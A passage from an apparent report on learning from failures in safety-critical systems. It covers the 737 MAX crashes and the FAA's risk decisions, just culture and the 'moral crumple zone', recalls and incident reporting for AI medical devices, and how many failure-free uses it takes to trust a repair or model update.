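An alert that activates when the aircraft's two sensors disagree could have pointed the mechanics to the fault. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX (2020) states that this alert worked on fewer than 20% of the aircraft. Boeing had known about the alert defect since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

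An AI's failures are often harder to notice than an aircraft going into a dive. If an AI misses a patient's cancer, the patient goes home reassured, and the doctor may never hear of the error. Staff who do notice an error may not report it. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed reasons for this, including oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. David Bates of Harvard University said that medicine often depends on spontaneous reports to find risks, which prevents less harm than people would like.

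Investigators also need records, which for an AI system should include the version in use, the data it received, what it displayed and what the person did next. After an infant died following a visit to a Penda clinic in Kenya, reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had seen the software's advice to give oxygen. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That is long enough for investigating a car crash but may be too short for a missed tumour, which can take a year or more to discover.

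A remedy can fail because it addresses only the last error. Suppose an AI confuses milligrams with micrograms and proposes a thousandfold overdose of a heart drug. If the maker blocks that dose of that drug, the AI can still make the same mistake with every other drug that comes in both units. A check on units would cover them all, but someone would have to test whether it also blocks correct doses.

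### Just culture and the moral crumple zone

People have little reason to report their own errors if they expect punishment. Airlines try to address this with a just culture. Under EU aviation law's definition, organisations with a just culture do not punish staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

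To draw the line, James Reason proposed asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. Answering that requires knowing how colleagues really behave. The operator in Uber's fatal crash looked away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving, according to records that Macrae collected. It is hard to judge whether this was unusual, because Uber rarely reviewed its videos of other operators.

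An employer's promise also does not bind prosecutors. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but they later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Anyone in a similar job who followed the case would have good reason to call a lawyer before talking to a safety investigator.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person nearest to a system's failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to Uber's operator and to a nurse who fails to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. They also quote Elish's argument that the autopilot on Air France 447 had not malfunctioned in any way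 that certification recognised, so the malfunction could only be attributed to the pilot.

How well the idea fits a case depends on whether the person had the information, time and means to prevent the harm. The Lion Air pilots lacked the information because Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. Uber's operator could see the road and could brake, so she bears some responsibility, although her employer had given her a job that people do badly. In the Air France case, the official investigators criticised the training and the cockpit displays as well as the pilots.

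Blaming the person closest to an accident is unfair when that person could have done little to prevent it. It is also dangerous, because people who think they have found the cause have less reason to fix the system quickly.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, sent airlines an emergency directive to add instructions to the flight manual within three days. If the tail kept pushing the nose down, pilots were to follow an existing checklist and cut power to the tail's motor. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) called this an "interim action" and put the cost at one hour's work, or $85, per aircraft.

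An inexpensive instruction that reaches every crew within days is a sensible first step. But neither the directive nor the bulletin Boeing had issued the day before mentioned MCAS by name. The bulletin listed the warnings that a faulty sensor could set off, but not the possibility that a crew might face many of them at once. Safety now depended entirely on pilots recognising the problem in time.

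On 3 December the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would have 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over its life if Boeing never fixed the software (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*). The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019.

The forecast of 15 crashes covered 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, so the decision may have been less reckless than that total suggests. The forecast works out to roughly one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. About 240 aircraft were in service at the time of the Lion Air crash, and Boeing was delivering about 30 more each month. At that rate, the chance of another crash before July was between 2% and 3%. Officials may have found that tolerable for a few months, but it was still a high risk for an airliner, since the FAA has to issue at least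 a directive when it expects more than 0.02 crashes over a fleet's life.

The weakest part of the estimate was its assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If the true figure had been one in ten, the same method would have given about 154 crashes. By December, two crews were known to have encountered the fault, and one had crashed. If the assumption was right, the chance of at least one failure in two encounters was only 2%. The FAA was studying the fault because a crew had crashed, so those two flights probably exaggerate how often crews would fail, but they were still a strong reason to doubt the assumption.

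Boeing assumed that pilots would respond successfully to MCAS within four seconds, although it had evidence that they might not. The House Transportation Committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. The NTSB later criticised Boeing for making the assumption without accounting for the many simultaneous warnings.

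The FAA had no good data of its own to replace the assumption. According to HSToday's summary of a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency lacked measurements of how pilots react to abnormal situations. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had once chosen such a number for a different analysis. The pilots he consulted gave widely varying answers, and he settled on one in 100. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's method did not fully account for uncertainty in its results. A range such as 15 to 150 crashes would have shown managers how uncertain the estimate was.

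The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS, which the agency had approved, until after the Lion Air crash, and began asking Boeing detailed questions about it in January 2019. That month Boeing wrote to the FAA that MCAS's changes did not affect flight safety, and proposed training that consisted only of reading. On 14 February the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told two members of Congress that the crash was a "one-off" and attributed it to the pilots' poor performance.

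Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's preliminary report indicates that the crew began the directive's procedure by cutting the power to the tail's motor. The procedure failed because they could not then move the tail by hand at the speed they had reached. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China, Britain, France, Germany and others grounded the aircraft within two days. The FAA waited until 13 March, when Boeing showed it that the two flights had followed similar paths and that wreckage from the second was consistent with MCAS having been active. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overridden internal recommendations. No MAX crashed during those three days. The agency's decision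 in December to keep the fleet flying, without deciding what evidence would lead it to ground the aircraft, did more harm.

The inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process, and recommended that it write down how it makes decisions such as whether to ground a fleet. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that, in a safety culture, letting staff raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive. The FAA could have committed in December to grounding the MAX fleet if test crews in a simulator failed more than one time in 100.

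The later correction was much broader than the first. The FAA's 2020 *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* replaced the 2018 directive and required new flight-control software, new display software, wiring changes, revised procedures, and a sensor test and check flight for each aircraft. Boeing had also reversed its position on training and recommended simulator sessions for all MAX pilots. By then the US fleet had been grounded for 20 months.

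### Recalls and incident reports in medicine

In the United States, the maker of a recalled medical device may correct it on site, often with a software update, instead of removing it from use. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had recalled 43 (4.8%) of 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA, the US medical device regulator. Half of those 43 were recalled within about 1.2 years of authorisation.

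This low percentage may mean that most of the devices work well, or that nobody has noticed their failures. Many have also had little time to fail. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* notes that the agency has been authorising more AI devices each year, so a large share are recent.

Manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices. That figure means little without a comparison with devices that were never recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) later made that comparison and found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled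 Medical Devices*, examined the same link and also considered whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. These studies cannot show that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because a company that skips clinical studies may also write worse software, and a company that monitors its products closely may recall more of them.

Incident reports should reveal problems before a recall is necessary. MAUDE, the American database for these reports, covers all medical devices. US law requires manufacturers and hospitals to report certain events, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether a system built for all devices captures the problems peculiar to AI. A broken pump is easy to recognise as a device problem, but a doctor who misses a tumour that the AI also failed to mark may not realise that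 the device contributed to the error.

MAUDE also cannot give a failure rate. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices that do not use AI, notes that many events go unreported and that the database does not record how often doctors use each device. Fifty reports could therefore come from 500 uses or five million.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner if someone has died or there is a serious threat to public health. Errors that result from a confusing design can count as incidents. It is less clear how to treat an AI that fails as often as its maker said it would. If an alarm has a stated sensitivity of 90%, its maker could regard missing one in ten of the patients it should flag as expected performance. Makers must also report significant increases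 in less serious incidents and expected side effects, but they can see an increase only if hospitals tell them about the misses.

The AI Act separately requires providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, also generally within 15 days. For medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 limits this duty to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves reports of injuries to the device rules. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation. Because these provisions concern high-risk systems, the postponement of the high-risk rules will probably delay their practical effect.

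Public collections of incidents need care too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes the Patriot missile that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003, and links to an entry on the MCAS crashes. Patriot and MCAS both used conventional automation, so a researcher who counted such entries to find out how AI fails would include some failures of other technology. The Patriot entry also names the US Navy as the operator, although the missile battery belonged to the Army.

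### How many safe uses it takes to trust a repair

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to make a dangerous error no more than once in 100,000 uses, and staff use it 1,000 times a day. An AI that just meets this target would make one such error every 100 days on average. A hundred days without an error would prove very little, because the same AI would have about a 37% chance of making none in that time by luck.

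The hospital needs about 300,000 uses without a failure, or 300 days, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the target. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of no failures in 300,000 uses would be 0.99999^300,000, or about 5%. Engineers use the rule of three as a shortcut. They divide three by the number of failure-free uses to get the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence at 95% confidence.

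A system that only just meets the target would almost always fail this test, because it has a 95% chance of at least one error in 300,000 uses. Even a system ten times safer would fail about one time in four. If one error occurs, the hospital needs about 474,000 uses in total to reach the same confidence.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If staff notice only half of them, 300,000 uses without a reported failure show only that the true rate is probably no higher than 1 in 50,000. Improving detection can therefore help as much as doubling the length of the trial.

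Fifty similar hospitals could record 300,000 uses in six days. That would speed up the test, but six days in July would not reveal an error that occurs only during the winter flu season. When a failure could kill someone, it is also wrong to gather most of the evidence on patients or passengers, so simulators, old records and hazard analysis have to come first.

### What survives a model update

An update can make much of this evidence outdated. If the maker replaces the model every month, each version gets only 30,000 uses at this hospital. Even if none of them fails, the hospital can conclude only that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the target. If it combined the results from several months, it would be assuming that the versions are equally safe, which is what it needs to find out.

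The maker can recover some of the evidence by running the new version on stored cases. Suppose the hospital has kept all 300,000 cases from the old version and knows how each turned out. If the new version gives a different answer in 1% of them, experts need to review those 3,000 cases. If they find no dangerous errors, the new version has also passed 300,000 cases without a failure.

This works only under demanding conditions. The stored cases must resemble future patients, and the maker must not have trained the new version on them, because it could then do well on those cases and badly on others. The method also tests the software without the people who use it, so it cannot show how nurses will cope if the new version misses different patients than the old one did.

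Replay is less useful for a system whose actions change what happens next. If a new driving model brakes a second earlier than the old one, the other cars will react differently, so the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Developers then have to use a simulator or begin again with cautious driving on real roads.

A predetermined change control plan can require such tests, but the old version's safety record still does not carry over to the new one. Makers can reduce this problem by releasing fewer, larger updates, but doing so delays useful repairs and makes the cause of any new failure harder to find.

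### When waiting for errors is acceptable

Whether an organisation can afford to learn from errors depends on several features of the system and its use.

| Feature | Correction afterwards may be enough if | Adjustment beforehand matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The worst result is a nuisance | One failure can kill |
| Frequency | Failures soon form a clear pattern | Failures are too rare to learn from in time |
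| Detectability | Someone notices at once | A failure looks like a normal result |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo the damage | The harm is permanent |
| Speed of deployment | A few sites try it first | Every site gets it on the same day |

Software that books hospital cleaners falls mostly in the middle column. If it sends a cleaner to an occupied bed, someone will notice, complain and send the cleaner elsewhere. A three-week hazard analysis would probably cost more than the errors it prevented.

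The 737 MAX belongs in the last column for every feature except detectability. Nobody could overlook the crash, but waiting for another one was still unacceptable. A sepsis network's failures are more common than the MAX's and much easier to miss, because some patients with sepsis die even with good care. A hospital that relies on complaints to find these failures may conclude that there are none.

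Managers can go wrong by focusing preventive work on the most frequent errors. Common errors produce plenty of data, so managers can often correct them quickly. A fatal error that happens once in 100,000 uses may do more total harm, and managers will learn about it slowly.

Speed of deployment is the feature managers can most easily change. Suppose an update causes a harmful error once in 1,000 uses and people take 30 days to notice and withdraw it. A hospital that uses the system 1,000 times a day would have about 30 errors, and 100 such hospitals that installed the update on the same day would have about 3,000. Kroll and colleagues describe a real case in conventional software, where a badly formatted update to a security product stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

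Releasing an update to one hospital first would limit the damage from a faulty update, but the other 99 would have to wait. If the update repairs a fault that is already harming patients, the delay would harm patients too. The maker could then warn all the hospitals immediately and release the repair in stages, although people may rely too heavily on a warning, as with the FAA's 2018 directive.

### What accidents can teach

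Some hazards are almost impossible to foresee. On one Space Shuttle mission, for example, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control computers each interpreted the signal differently. Medical trials can also miss hazards, for more ordinary reasons. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* explains that trials before approval enrol fairly small, carefully selected groups under controlled conditions. If a fault affects one patient in 20,000, a trial of 500 people will almost certainly miss it.

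An organisation needs a good way to learn from failures involving these hazards, however careful it was beforehand. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024) summarises research suggesting that reactive risk management becomes more important as uncertainty grows, and that the two approaches complement each other. It is reasonable to apply this argument to AI, because its behaviour in a new setting is often hard to predict.

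Boeing employees had discussed the MAX's hazard by email before the first crash, so it would be a poor excuse to say that nobody could have foreseen it. In June 2016, an employee who represented the FAA's interests inside the company asked colleagues what would happen if the sensor was faulty. An engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another employee wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, but did not think this was a safety issue. Either a better answer in 2016 or a better investigation after the first crash could have found the hazard.

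The reactive and proactive approaches overlap. A repair made after an accident in one hospital is a preventive measure for every other hospital that adopts it. Palantir reportedly changed the Maven targeting system in reaction to the Minab strike, and those changes could prevent errors in later strikes. An airline's safety management system uses reports of small errors to prevent large ones. A useful measure of such a system is how much harm occurs before something changes, so the ideal is to learn from near misses. The Lion Air crew's flight on 28 October was a near miss, but nobody learned from it in time.

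### The evidence for one approach over the other

No trial appears to have compared harm to people in organisations that mainly use proactive adjustment with harm in similar organisations that rely on reactive correction. McGee's interviews with nine practitioners in British financial firms can show how they think about AI risk, but not whether their methods prevent failures. The link between missing clinical studies and recalls is the closest thing to a numerical comparison for AI devices. It supports testing beforehand, though recalls are a poor measure of harm.

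Before-and-after comparisons of incident reports have a similar weakness. A hospital that starts looking for problems will usually record more of them, so it may look more dangerous even if its safety is improving. The MAX is an example of correction that came too late, but one case chosen because it ended in disaster cannot show how often quick repairs succeed.

Researchers could compare the two approaches fairly using AI tools whose errors are common, mild and easy to reverse. They would randomly assign hospitals about to adopt the same scheduling or paperwork tool to two groups. One group would carry out a hazard analysis and set limits before starting, and the other would start at once and spend the same amount of staff time investigating and fixing errors. Outside reviewers would check a random sample of cases in every hospital, so that the results did not depend on what staff chose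 to report. The results might not apply to aircraft or sepsis alarms, where it would be unethical to leave one group without preventive safeguards.
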